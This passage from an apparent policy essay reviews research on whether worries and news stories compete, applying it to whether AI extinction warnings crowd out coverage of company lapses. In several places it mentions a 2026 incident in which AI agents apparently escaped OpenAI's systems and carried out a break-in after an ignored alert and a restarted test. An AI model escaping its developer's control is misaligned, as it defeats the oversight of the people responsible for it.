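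An experiment can supply the comparison these surveys lack. In May 2021 Ekinci and Van Lange randomly assigned 402 people in the United Kingdom to read either a grim article about the pandemic or an article about the history of doors. The pandemic group also wrote down what worried them most about it. Their anxiety averaged 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 for the people who read about doors. Each participant then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The two groups' average donations differed by about five pence, and their stated willingness to act for the environment did not differ significantly either. A second experiment, with 400 people, found no effect on willingness to help refugees.

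These results count against the finite pool, with some reservations. Ekinci and Van Lange measured action, not how much people worried about the climate. They also raised anxiety rather than worry, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, also distinguishes the two. After more than a year of the pandemic, the people who read about doors were already worried about COVID-19 too, so the COVID-19 article could only add to a fear that both groups had.

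### Worry and attention in the same study

The British figures suggest that attention can shift without a change in worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tests attention and worry separately. Weber, the hypothesis's best-known proponent, was a co-author.

The data came from the United States, Italy and China. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster about the project, describes daily records from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. They consisted of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys that followed the same people over time, so the team could check whether a person's worry about the climate rose or fell as they grew more worried about the virus.

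As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. A separate analysis that also followed people over time, using a large American sample, confirmed both results. In the earlier analysis, people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate as well. As COVID-19 cases increased, people likewise paid less attention to terrorism but worried about it more.

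Following the same people over time removes one of the main flaws in this kind of research. Some people are anxious about everything, so a survey that compares anxious people with calm ones will find that worries go together even if one never causes another. Temperament cannot explain why the same person worries more in April than in January, but a bad few months could. Someone who has lost a job, or who spends the evening reading the news, may become more worried about several things at once. The positive link is therefore weak evidence that fear of the virus caused fear about the climate. It is better evidence against the finite-pool hypothesis. To keep that hypothesis, one has to suppose that a shared cause raised both worries enough to hide any reduction that one caused in the other.

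Worry might also have spread between the coronavirus and climate change only because the two threats resemble each other. *Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) found that people see them as similar in many ways. Sisco and colleagues tested this explanation and found that perceived similarity accounted for only part of the link between the two worries.

Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to COVID-19, both on Twitter and in the news, which is an exception in the attention results that matters for AI. The pandemic had closed businesses, so people who discussed it also discussed jobs. Attention fell for subjects unconnected with the virus but grew for problems that the virus had made worse.

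The poster concluded that "worry begets worry". Sisco and colleagues made a more cautious claim in 2023, writing that there may be a finite pool of attention and that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

### War in Ukraine

A war can frighten people more than a pandemic, so it might exhaust people's capacity for worry even though COVID-19 did not. In September and October 2023, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology surveyed 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine by telephone, using Błaszczyk and Dyczek's questions. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years.

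Just over half answered 10, meaning that the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56 per cent were rather or very worried about the weather, compared with 44 per cent of those who answered 5 or less. After adjusting for age, gender, region and type of settlement, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the first group as in the second. People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ significantly from those who answered 5 or less.

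Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a severe shock makes people more alert to other dangers. But some people choose the end of any scale they are offered, which would explain equally well why the link appears only at 10. There was no survey from before the war, and Ukraine was in a drought at the time. The war had also damaged the environment, most visibly when the Nova Kakhovka dam was blown up, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek leave open whether respondents separated such damage from climate change. The survey is still hard to reconcile with a small, fixed pool of worry, which should have left people who said the war had completely changed their lives with little worry about climate change.

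### Worry and priority

A person can worry equally about two things and still have to choose which to deal with first. Much of the evidence that seems to support the idea of a finite pool of worry comes from surveys that force this choice.

Marasco et al. analysed Eurobarometer surveys, the European Union's regular opinion polls, from 31 countries between 2012 and 2019, using equations that ecologists developed for competing species. Economic concern lowered environmental concern, a finite-pool effect, 60.6 per cent of the time, but environmental concern raised economic concern 61.7 per cent of the time. Marasco et al. picture a pyramid of worries with the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where other worries most easily displace it.

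But the study is only weak evidence about worry, though it is good evidence about priorities. The survey asked people to name at most two important issues that they personally faced, so someone who already had two and wanted to add rising prices had to drop one, even if it still worried them. The equations also describe each topic's share of the answers, so when one topic gains appeal, the shares of the others necessarily fall.

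Liu and colleagues support their Nanjing result with the World Risk Poll, an international survey with the same limitation. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of people who named a health risk as the greatest threat in their daily lives rose from 14.7 to 19.6 per cent, while the share who named pollution fell from 0.62 to 0.38 per cent. Each person could name only one threat, so someone who still worried about smog but now worried more about the virus would have added to the fall.

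Surveys that let people rate each threat separately avoid this problem, but their scales have a maximum. A person who already calls climate change extremely worrying cannot report a further rise. This hides affect generalization more than it hides a finite pool of worry, because people at the top of the scale can still report a fall. The Argentine farmers' worry about politics began at 8.6 out of 10, so a small fall was easier to register than a rise. In Stefkovics and colleagues' data, concern grew most in the countries where it had started lowest, as one would expect if high starting levels had limited the rise elsewhere.

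A change in priorities may matter more to the distraction argument than a change in worry. A voter who still worries about biased software but now ranks it below extinction may stop asking candidates about it. These studies offer little support for critics who say that catastrophic-risk framing lowers concern about present harms, and somewhat more for those who say it lowers the priority people give those harms.

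### Two risks from one technology

The studies mostly pair threats that have separate causes and remedies; a vaccine, for example, does not reduce carbon emissions. But the dangers that AI might kill everyone and that it might leak someone's bank details come from the same technology and often the same companies. It is not obvious whether, given this connection, concern about one should raise or lower concern about the other.

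On either version of affect generalization, worry should spread more easily between closely associated threats. A person who has just read that an AI company's agents escaped its control has a new reason to doubt the company's care with private data. Swoboda and colleagues describe a similar process that works through reasoning, in which concern about extinction leads people to look at a wide range of problems. The rise in attention to unemployment during the pandemic is also consistent with worry spreading this way. If talk of catastrophe makes people discuss AI companies more, some of that discussion will be about what the companies have already done.

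The direction of displacement also weakens the critics' case. In the research, the new threat was usually close and urgent, such as a virus or a recession, and the threat it might displace was more distant. Critics of catastrophic-risk framing fear the opposite, that a distant threat will displace present harms. In Marasco et al.'s results, concern about the environment lowered economic concern 38.3 per cent of the time, much less often than the reverse. If AI worries form a similar pyramid, with fear of losing a job to software near the bottom and fear of extinction near the top, the fear of extinction would more often give way. This is consistent with the results of Hoes and Gilardi, who did not find that headlines about existential risk lowered concern about immediate harms.

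When two risks are closely connected, people may also trade one off against the other. Liu and colleagues distinguish unrelated risks from those that people weigh in a single decision, as when someone accepts nuclear power because it may limit climate change. An AI company could encourage a similar trade-off by arguing that the world is safer if a careful laboratory builds the most powerful systems first. Anyone persuaded by this might fear catastrophe more and therefore forgive the laboratory's lapses. Even without such a trade-off, people might forgive a failure such as a leaked password because it seems minor compared with human extinction. Liu and colleagues found that Nanjing residents accepted a given level of pollution more readily in 2022 than before the pandemic, perhaps because it seemed minor compared with a deadly virus.

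Weber described another possibility, which she called the single action bias. People who worry about a risk often take one step against it and then stop, because the step relieves the worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an x-ray often stop looking for others. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their land or to have bought crop insurance. A step against one threat should not relieve worry about an unrelated one, but a single measure on AI might relieve worry about both catastrophic risks and operational failures. People worried about AI in general might relax once a government set up an institute to study loss of control, even if the institute had no power over companies' security failures.

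How long people have had a worry may matter too. If Evensen and colleagues are right, concern about climate change lasted through the pandemic in Britain because people had been worrying about it for years. Many people have also had years to form a view about online fraud or biased algorithms. But hardly anyone had an opinion about how OpenAI responds to its security alerts before the summer of 2026, so that concern may be much easier to displace.

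## Attention: how issues compete for space in the news

Attention may be limited even when worry is not, because each news story takes up page space or airtime, and someone has to report it. Sisco and colleagues observed that during the pandemic, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. If catastrophic-risk framing crowds anything out, the effect is more likely to show up in the news than in people's fears.

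In the early 1990s, an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, long enough for 12 to 15 stories, according to the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). The front page of the *New York Times* regularly carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding to the volume of news, but Zhu doubted that they increased the number of issues the public could follow. When researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five. The internet has since removed most of the limits on space, but readers and reporters still have limited time.

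### Zhu's zero-sum theory

Agenda-setting is the process by which news coverage influences which issues people consider important. Zhu argued that it is a zero-sum process, in which one issue can rise only at the expense of others, and expressed the idea in an equation:

ΔP = b Σ(Mₜ₋₁ × Qₜ₋₁) − c Σ(Nₜ₋₁ × Pₜ₋₁)

P is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that share over one period (a week in Zhu's test). M is the number of news stories about the issue. Q is the share of people who name a competing issue, and N is the number of stories about that competing issue. The subscript t−1 means the values on the right come from the week before, since a story has to appear before it can change anyone's mind. Σ means summing over all the competing issues. The constants b and c, which Zhu estimated from data, are the rates at which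 coverage changes people's minds.

The term before the minus sign represents recruitment, in which stories about an issue draw people away from its competitors. The term after it represents defection, in which stories about the competitors draw people away from the issue. Suppose 30 per cent of people name crime as the most important problem and 20 per cent name inflation. Last week there were 10 stories about crime and 30 about inflation, and b and c are both 0.005. Crime gains 1 percentage point from inflation (0.005 × 10 × 20) and loses 4.5 points to it (0.005 × 30 × 30), so its share falls from 30 to 26.5 per cent. An issue that many people already name loses more when a competitor gets publicity, because defection rises with P.

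Zhu tested the equation on the three problems that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. The data covered 48 weeks of *New York Times* front pages and evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC, together with 16 national opinion polls.

The deficit and the Gulf conflict competed for public attention, as the theory predicted. Stories about the deficit drew attention away from the conflict, mostly around the federal government shutdown in October 1990. Stories about the conflict drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again as American-led forces built up in the region. The effects were about equally strong in both directions.

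The recession was an exception to the theory, because stories about the war and the deficit increased rather than reduced the share of people who named it. Zhu called this one-way attraction and suggested that it happened because reporters covering the war or the deficit often speculated about the damage to the economy.

Zhu still considered competition the general rule, because four of the six relationships between pairs of issues ran in the predicted direction. But two of those four, the effects of recession news on concern about the deficit and the war, were not statistically significant. The 48 weekly figures for public opinion were also interpolated in straight lines from only 16 polls. And the three issues accounted for about 40 per cent of poll answers, so the test did not measure shifts in concern between them and other issues. The study is reasonable evidence that two big stories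 can compete, but its recession result suggests that related stories may not.

Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, covered a much longer period, compiling the Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They examined whether issues rose at each other's expense, rose together or moved independently. Competition was the dominant pattern, and the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the six decades, even though television, cable and the internet transformed the news.

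Some of this competition arises because the survey question forces people to choose, as in the European surveys that Marasco et al. analysed. But this doesn't explain why some kinds of issue competed more than others when the question was the same for all of them. Issues involving materialist values, broadly prosperity and physical security, were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together. AI issues fall into both groups, because extinction and job losses threaten security while biased software is closer to a question of rights. Peng and Zhu's result therefore gives no single prediction for how AI issues will affect each other.

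### What officials do when the news is busy

When one story pushes another out of the news, accountability suffers only if the lost coverage would have made a difference. Comparing heavily covered incidents with lightly covered ones cannot settle this, because serious incidents attract both reporters and officials. Economists have therefore used natural experiments, in which an event changes how much coverage an incident gets for reasons unrelated to the incident. For example, the Olympic Games can displace news of a foreign earthquake, but their date has no effect on how much damage the earthquake does.

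In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) applied this idea to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American government sent relief to 19 per cent of them. For each disaster, they recorded whether the main television networks covered it and whether it coincided with the Olympics. They also measured how busy the news was by the number of minutes that newscasts gave to their top three stories, which they called news pressure. News pressure reached its highest level of 1995, 16 and a half minutes, on the night a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder.

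A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news than a similar one at another time, and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. To have the same chance of relief, it had to kill three times as many people as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster when news pressure was highest had to kill six times as many people as one when news pressure was lowest to have the same chance.

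News coverage mattered mostly in borderline cases. Officials were certain to help after the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, whatever else was on television, and they ignored many small disasters regardless of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg thought coverage was unlikely to have raised the chance of relief by more than 16 percentage points on average across all disasters. For disasters that reached the news only because little else was happening, they estimated an effect of about 70 points, though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be as low as 20.

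One objection is that a huge story may distract officials, who would then neglect a flood abroad even if television covered it. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore excluded the one-third of cases each year that occurred when the news was busiest. Their estimate of the effect of coverage hardly changed, although it became less certain. They also warn that news may matter more in foreign policy, where voters have little other information, than in domestic policy.

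*Scandal Potential* (Nyhan, 2015) bears more directly on accountability than the evidence on aid does, because it studies scandals involving American presidents and their administrations from 1977 to 2008. It dates the start of each of the 28 scandals from the first front-page *Washington Post* story to use the word "scandal" in the reporter's own voice. Competing news made scandals less likely to begin and reduced coverage of those already under way. To test whether competing news caused these effects, Nyhan used disasters and tragedies that the administration had not brought about.

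Nyhan's explanation is that news organisations have few reporters and little space, so they are less able to pursue an allegation when other big stories need covering. Opposition politicians also hold back when they expect other news to leave them little coverage. For example, the volume of news after the attacks of September 11, 2001 helped to protect Thomas White, the "scandal-plagued" Army Secretary, for much of 2002. Nyhan accepts that some evidence is strong enough to cause a scandal whatever else is in the news. As with disaster relief, competing news matters most in borderline cases.

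In *Politicians under Investigation*, Garz and Sörensen (2017) studied whether news coverage made German politicians more likely to resign. They identified 269 occasions between 2005 and 2014 on which members of national or state parliaments lost their immunity so that prosecutors could investigate them. These cases received less coverage when the lead story in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* was long, a sign that something important had happened elsewhere. Using that variation, they estimated that going from no coverage to an average amount raised the chance of resignation by 6.4 percentage points. This effect is large, since only 17 of the 269 cases (about 6 per cent) ended in resignation, but with so few resignations, a few unusual cases could strongly affect the estimate.

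Garz and Sörensen found no evidence that coverage affected whether courts convicted the politicians. This matters for the distraction argument, which assumes that press attention affects what investigators do. Publicity can lead a politician to resign through embarrassment or pressure from allies, but prosecutors and judges work from their own evidence. If AI incidents follow the German pattern, fewer stories about a lapse would make an executive less likely to step down but would have little effect on a regulator who had already opened a case.

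When other news broke, the German newspapers dropped reports about politicians who shared their ideology and kept reports about those who did not. Garz and Sörensen suggest that a big event gave editors a welcome excuse to do this. An editor who would rather not embarrass an AI company might likewise use a new warning about extinction as an excuse to drop a story about the company's ignored alerts, but an editor who distrusts the company would probably run the story anyway.

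### Choosing a busy day

Those in power can also exploit crowded news by choosing when to act. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2015) compares the dates of Israeli and Palestinian attacks from 2000 to 2011 with what was on American television. It lists 159 days on which scheduled events, such as elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup, were likely to dominate the news. Israeli forces carried out a deadly attack on 53.2 per cent of those days and on 38.7 per cent of other days. Accounting for the season, earlier Palestinian attacks and other factors reduced the difference from 14.5 to 11 percentage points.

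Several comparisons support Durante and Zhuravskaya's conclusion that Israeli authorities chose the dates deliberately. Israeli attacks were no more common during natural and man-made disasters in the United States, which also filled the news but which nobody could plan around. The timing of targeted killings of militant leaders, which are hard to postpone, showed no link to other major news, but the link was clear for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such timing in Palestinian attacks. The groups behind these attacks had less reason to avoid publicity, which could help them recruit supporters and raise money.

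The attacks were timed most closely to the next day's news. To find out why, Durante and Zhuravskaya had analysts watch 755 television reports. Same-day and next-day reports were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports more often showed funerals and interviews with relatives. The attackers therefore did not need to prevent all coverage if a competing event could displace the most damaging part of it.

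The study could not establish whether busy news changed the number of attacks or only their dates. If officials postponed an attack when they expected a quiet news day, there would be about 12 deadly attacks a month however busy the news was. If they cancelled it, there would be about seven in a month of quiet news and 18 in a month of busy news. The same uncertainty applies to accountability elsewhere. A company that delays an embarrassing disclosure by a week avoids some publicity but still has to disclose.

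Djourelova and Durante (2021), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, found similar behaviour among US presidents over four decades. Presidents were more likely to sign executive orders just before days when other important stories dominated the news. This pattern appeared only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress and so was likely to criticise them. As in the Israeli case, the timing matched predictable news, not surprises.

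The closest parallel to an AI company's lapse is a data breach. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) studied breach announcements by American firms between 2008 and 2018, using the *Wall Street Journal* to measure news pressure, or how busy the business news was. Firms announced 4.44 per cent more breaches when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, which corresponds to a moderately busy day. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, breaches with internal causes, and breaches that exposed health data or login credentials.

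An increase of 4.44 per cent is small, but the difference in market losses was large. The median fall in a firm's stock market value was $347 million when the firm announced a breach on an average news day and $85 million when news pressure was one standard deviation above average. Even investors, who have money at stake, reacted much less when there was more news. In INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022), Foerderer recommended that lawmakers cut the deadline for disclosing a breach from 30 days to three, which would leave firms little room to choose the date.

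An AI company could use the same tactic during an election or a war, even if nobody mentioned extinction. If the main danger is that companies disclose their lapses on busy news days to avoid attention, a short deadline for disclosure would help more than persuading people to talk less about catastrophe.

### When one issue lifts another

In all these studies, the competing stories were unrelated to the case being studied. The O.J. Simpson verdict, for example, gave reporters no reason to mention a flood in Asia. But an extinction warning and a security failure at an AI company are both about AI, and coverage of one story sometimes increases coverage of a related one.

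Eisensee and Strömberg looked for disaster fatigue, the idea that audiences grow bored when one disaster follows another, and found the opposite. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type, on a different continent, within the previous three days. They were cautious about the cause, because both disasters might have come at a time when the public already cared about such events. But an editor who has just run a report on an earthquake could plausibly think another one worth covering.

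Health news shows a similar pattern. Zhu cites a study by James Hertog, Emily Kahn and John Finnegan in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing. Sisco and colleagues also found that attention to unemployment rose with attention to COVID-19. In each case, as with the Gulf conflict and the recession, reporting on one problem gave people a reason to discuss another.

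Climate change is the most useful comparison for AI, because it is a single large threat within a field of more immediate ones. *Ascendant Public Opinion*, a study of American attitudes to the environment, reports that climate change took up a growing share of environmental news and became the problem most strongly associated with general environmental concern. Surveys that followed the same people over time suggest that opinions about the climate mostly shaped opinions about the environment, rather than the reverse. Americans became more concerned about the environment than they would otherwise have been, and more divided by party.

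A critic of catastrophic-risk framing could accept all of this. Climate change raised concern about the environment as a whole while taking a larger share of environmental coverage, and a campaigner against river pollution might have preferred a smaller movement that paid more attention to rivers. The political division is also a drawback, since a problem with support from both parties may lose it when voters associate that problem with a more divisive one. Coverage of extinction risk could likewise make more people care about AI while leaving less coverage for individual companies' failures.

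A dramatic event can also bring attention to a lapse that would otherwise have had none. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, American networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages, which develop slowly and have fewer spectacular events to report. A food shortage had to kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one.

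Most operational lapses are even less spectacular. When an employee reads an alert and lets a test continue, there is nothing to film. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems in July 2026, the June 27 decision would probably have interested nobody outside the company. The break-in gave reporters a reason to ask about that decision, and the idea of out-of-control machines made the break-in even more newsworthy. Rogue-agent framing may therefore bring a lapse more coverage than it would get with no story at all, but less than it would get in an equally prominent story about careless managers.

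### When extinction stories compete with incident stories

Whether stories about extinction displace stories about incidents depends on whether they compete for space with all news or only with other AI stories. If a newscast has room for 13 stories and the producer drops one at random to fit in a new warning about extinction, a report on an AI company ignoring an alert would be dropped one time in 13. If the producer wants only one AI story a night, the warning would replace the report every time. Critics who say that extinction warnings crowd out incident reports are therefore most likely to be right about general news programmes that treat AI as a single topic.

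Outside that case, the effect is probably small. During the Olympics, the American networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Games for about two weeks, which lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by only about 5 percentage points. An open letter about extinction produces far less news. Such letters could displace many reports of AI incidents only if the two competed directly for the space editors set aside for AI, and the natural experiments did not examine that kind of competition.

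Reporters' time is limited, as well as space in the news. A reporter can write up an open letter in an afternoon, while finding out who ignored an alert may take weeks of interviews and requests for documents. One letter therefore takes little time away from an investigation, but a steady supply of letters, speeches and predictions could take much more, because each can become a quick story that readers will click on. If an editor has only one AI reporter, these stories may fill the year and leave a company uninvestigated, even though the editor never decided against investigating it.

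Hiring more reporters eases this problem. If readers' fear of extinction leads a news organisation to hire a second AI reporter, one can follow the debate while the other investigates companies. The second reporter would also develop sources inside the laboratories, and an engineer who talks about long-term safety may also know about last month's security failure. Extinction stories and incident stories would then increase together. But readers would have no more time than before, and may read only the more frightening story.

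In Zhu's equation, stories about extinction reduce the share of people who name AI incidents as the most important problem only if the two count as competing issues. If readers instead think of both as a single issue called "AI", one of the four or five they can name, coverage of either subject helps keep it there. A politician who responds to that worry might reasonably choose rules on catastrophic risk, penalties for lax security, or both.

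Timing may put lapses at a disadvantage even when interest in AI is high. Of the disasters that reached American television, 85 per cent appeared on only one day. News of a break-in can spread within hours, but the facts about who approved what usually take longer to come out. A report that appears three weeks later has to compete with other news as a new story. If the first day's coverage was mostly about a machine that escaped, editors may think they have already covered the incident and see the manager's decision as a detail.

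Extinction risk and operational lapses can also compete for space within a single article. A reporter who uses 500 of 800 words on whether humans are losing control of AI has 300 left for the alerts, the restart and the people responsible. A count of stories can miss this difference because it would record one article about an AI incident either way. In the Israeli study, reports that gave the same casualty figures differed in whether viewers saw the victims' families. Similarly, articles about the same AI incident can differ in whether readers learn who knew about the alert and what that person decided.

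## Experiments with messages about more than one risk

A news story about an AI break-in can mention both human extinction and a manager's decision to restart a test. Such a story uses competing-risk framing, which presents one risk beside another. Experiments are the best way to find out how these messages affect readers, because researchers can randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their responses. Counts of newspaper stories don't provide that comparison. But experiments differ in which messages they compare, and some results that seem to conflict come from studies of different questions.

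### What each design can show

To test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about ignored security alerts at AI companies, researchers could give some people a warning about extinction, give others nothing, and then ask everyone about the alerts. If the people who read the warning cared less, it displaced a concern they already had. This is the most direct test of the distraction argument, although a warning that names only one risk doesn't present risks as competing.

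Researchers could instead give one group a report about the alerts and another group the same report with a paragraph on extinction added. Comparing how concerned the two groups were about the alerts would show whether the added paragraph weakened or strengthened the report's effect. Even if it weakened the effect, people who read the longer version might still care more about the alerts than people who had read nothing, so this comparison alone cannot show that mentioning extinction leaves the public less concerned about them than before.

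A message can also set two risks against each other, as can a survey question that makes people choose between them. As in the surveys that let people name only one or two problems, the answers are evidence of which risk people prioritize, not of how concerned they are about each.

Both sides of the AI debate have used competing-risk framings. The 2023 CAIS statement put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and the editors of *Nature* contrasted a future AI doomsday with today's risks. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raises the possibility that comparing AI with other major threats provokes a backlash. This might happen because people rate the other threats very highly or because they don't find the comparison credible. The data did not clearly show such a backlash.

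### Climate change beside a pandemic and a war

The most relevant experiments on competing risks concern climate policy. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Genschel and colleagues ran a survey experiment with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite this experiment as evidence that mentioning other crises can divert people from climate concerns.

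Participants read a short text and then said whether they supported taxes on fossil fuels. Some read a statement about the climate crisis. Others read a version that also mentioned COVID-19, or one that also mentioned Russian military aggression. A control group read a neutral sentence.

About 28 per cent of the control group supported fuel taxes. Support was around 40 per cent among people who had read about climate change alone, but only about 30 per cent among those whose statement also mentioned COVID-19 or Russia. Mentioning another crisis removed nearly all the extra support from the climate message, but did not reduce support below the control group's level.

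The longer statements might have worked less well only because the extra words diluted the message. Genschel and colleagues could partly check this, because another group read that the effects of climate change might lie far in the future, if they came at all. Support in that group was still about 37 per cent, so casting doubt on the threat reduced support much less than mentioning a different crisis did.

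Genschel and colleagues conclude that the other crises distracted people from the reason for the tax. Their participants still tended to regard all three crises as highly important, which fits a change in focus better than a loss of worry. The results don't suggest that the war lowered support by reminding people of their energy bills. If that were the reason, mentioning the war should have reduced support for the tax more than mentioning COVID-19 did, and poorer people should have reacted more strongly than richer ones, but neither happened.

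The same month, Rinscheid and Koos (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*. They asked 5,438 Germans to imagine the coming autumn. Some imagined a worse war that cut off Russian raw materials and sharply raised prices, others imagined a new coronavirus mutation and severe restrictions on daily life, and others imagined both. The comparison group imagined that the war had ended and the pandemic was mostly under control. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to bear higher costs and to give up personal freedoms to limit climate change.

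Imagining the war did not significantly change either answer. Imagining the pandemic raised willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedoms by 0.15. Imagining both crises raised them by 0.13 and 0.22. These increases are small on a seven-point scale, but they are evidence against the idea that a new crisis reduces people's willingness to act on an old one. The effect on willingness to give up freedoms was largest among people who trusted the government or were already very concerned about the climate.

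Rinscheid and Koos deliberately left out a group that read nothing about either crisis. Germans were already thinking about both in April 2022, so such a group would have been alarmed to an unknown degree. The drawback is that the comparison group was asked to imagine relief, in the form of peace and an end to the pandemic. Some of these people may not have believed it, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

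The two results are compatible. Place and time explain little of the difference, because Germany was one of the 17 countries in the larger survey and both surveys ran in the same month. But the studies made different comparisons. Genschel and colleagues compared a climate message alone with a climate message plus another crisis, while Rinscheid and Koos compared the presence of a crisis with its absence. Even in the larger survey, people who read about climate change and the war supported fuel taxes at least as much as people who read about neither.

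The final questions also differed. Rinscheid and Koos mentioned climate change in theirs, so all participants had just been reminded of it when they answered. Genschel and colleagues asked about "fuel taxes" and avoided the term "carbon taxes" because it would have brought the climate to mind. Their participants had to connect the tax to the climate themselves, and a reminder of another crisis made them less likely to do so.

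This suggests a way for catastrophic-risk framing to crowd out support for a remedy without reducing anyone's concern. Someone might support a three-day deadline for disclosing break-ins only when a recent break-in is fresh in their mind. If the article that reminds them of it ends with paragraphs on extinction, they may be less likely to connect the break-in with the deadline. However, fear of losing control of AI gives people a reason to want AI companies to disclose failures, whereas COVID-19 gave Europeans no reason to tax petrol. The loss of support could therefore be much smaller for two AI risks than for two unrelated crises, or the second risk could increase support.

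Genschel and colleagues also had no group that read only about COVID-19 or only about Russia. They could measure how much a second crisis weakened the climate message, but not how that crisis alone would have affected support for fuel taxes.

Average results can also hide opposite reactions. Lindahl et al. (2026) compared climate-change and energy-security framings of policy. The climate framing won more support from people who already put the climate first and less from people who put the economy or immigration first. Lindahl et al. conclude that framing changes who supports a policy more than how many do. An extinction warning might likewise make some readers want stricter oversight of AI companies and others dismiss the whole subject, with little change in average support for oversight.

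### Existential headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments about AI in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21 (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans on June 13 (Study 3). Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered a total of 69 hypotheses before the studies, so readers can check that they made their predictions before seeing the data.

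Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone or political slant.

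On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this capability rating might mix up how probable people thought a harm was with how bad they thought it would be. In Study 2 they asked instead about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred, both on scales from 1 to 10. In Study 3 they used all three ratings and measured capability on both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales.

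The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale in Study 3 the increase was 0.31, with weaker statistical support. The distraction argument depends on what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
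|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will get some low P values by chance, and the adjusted figures allow for this. After the adjustment, only the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant. That increase suggests that concern spread from existential to immediate harms, as affect generalization predicts, but it was measured with the question that Hoes and Gilardi later considered flawed.

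The only decrease is in Study 2, where people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The adjusted P value is 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to matter. One could reasonably conclude from Study 2 alone that existential headlines make present harms look minor, although they also seemed to make those harms look more likely.

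The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate for impact was a rise of 0.11 points (P = 0.45). That P value puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.146 points (0.11 ÷ 0.755). A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.29 points, on either side of the estimate, from about −0.18 to +0.40. At that level of confidence, the result roughly rules out a distraction effect that lowers impact by more than 0.18 points.

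Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than about 0.18 points, or 2 per cent of the scale's range. It clearly excludes a fall as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2, but not small effects or large effects on a few people. If nine readers in a hundred lowered their ratings by two points and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.18. Intervals calculated the same way for the other ten-point ratings in Study 3 are about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability and −0.19 to +0.33 for likelihood.

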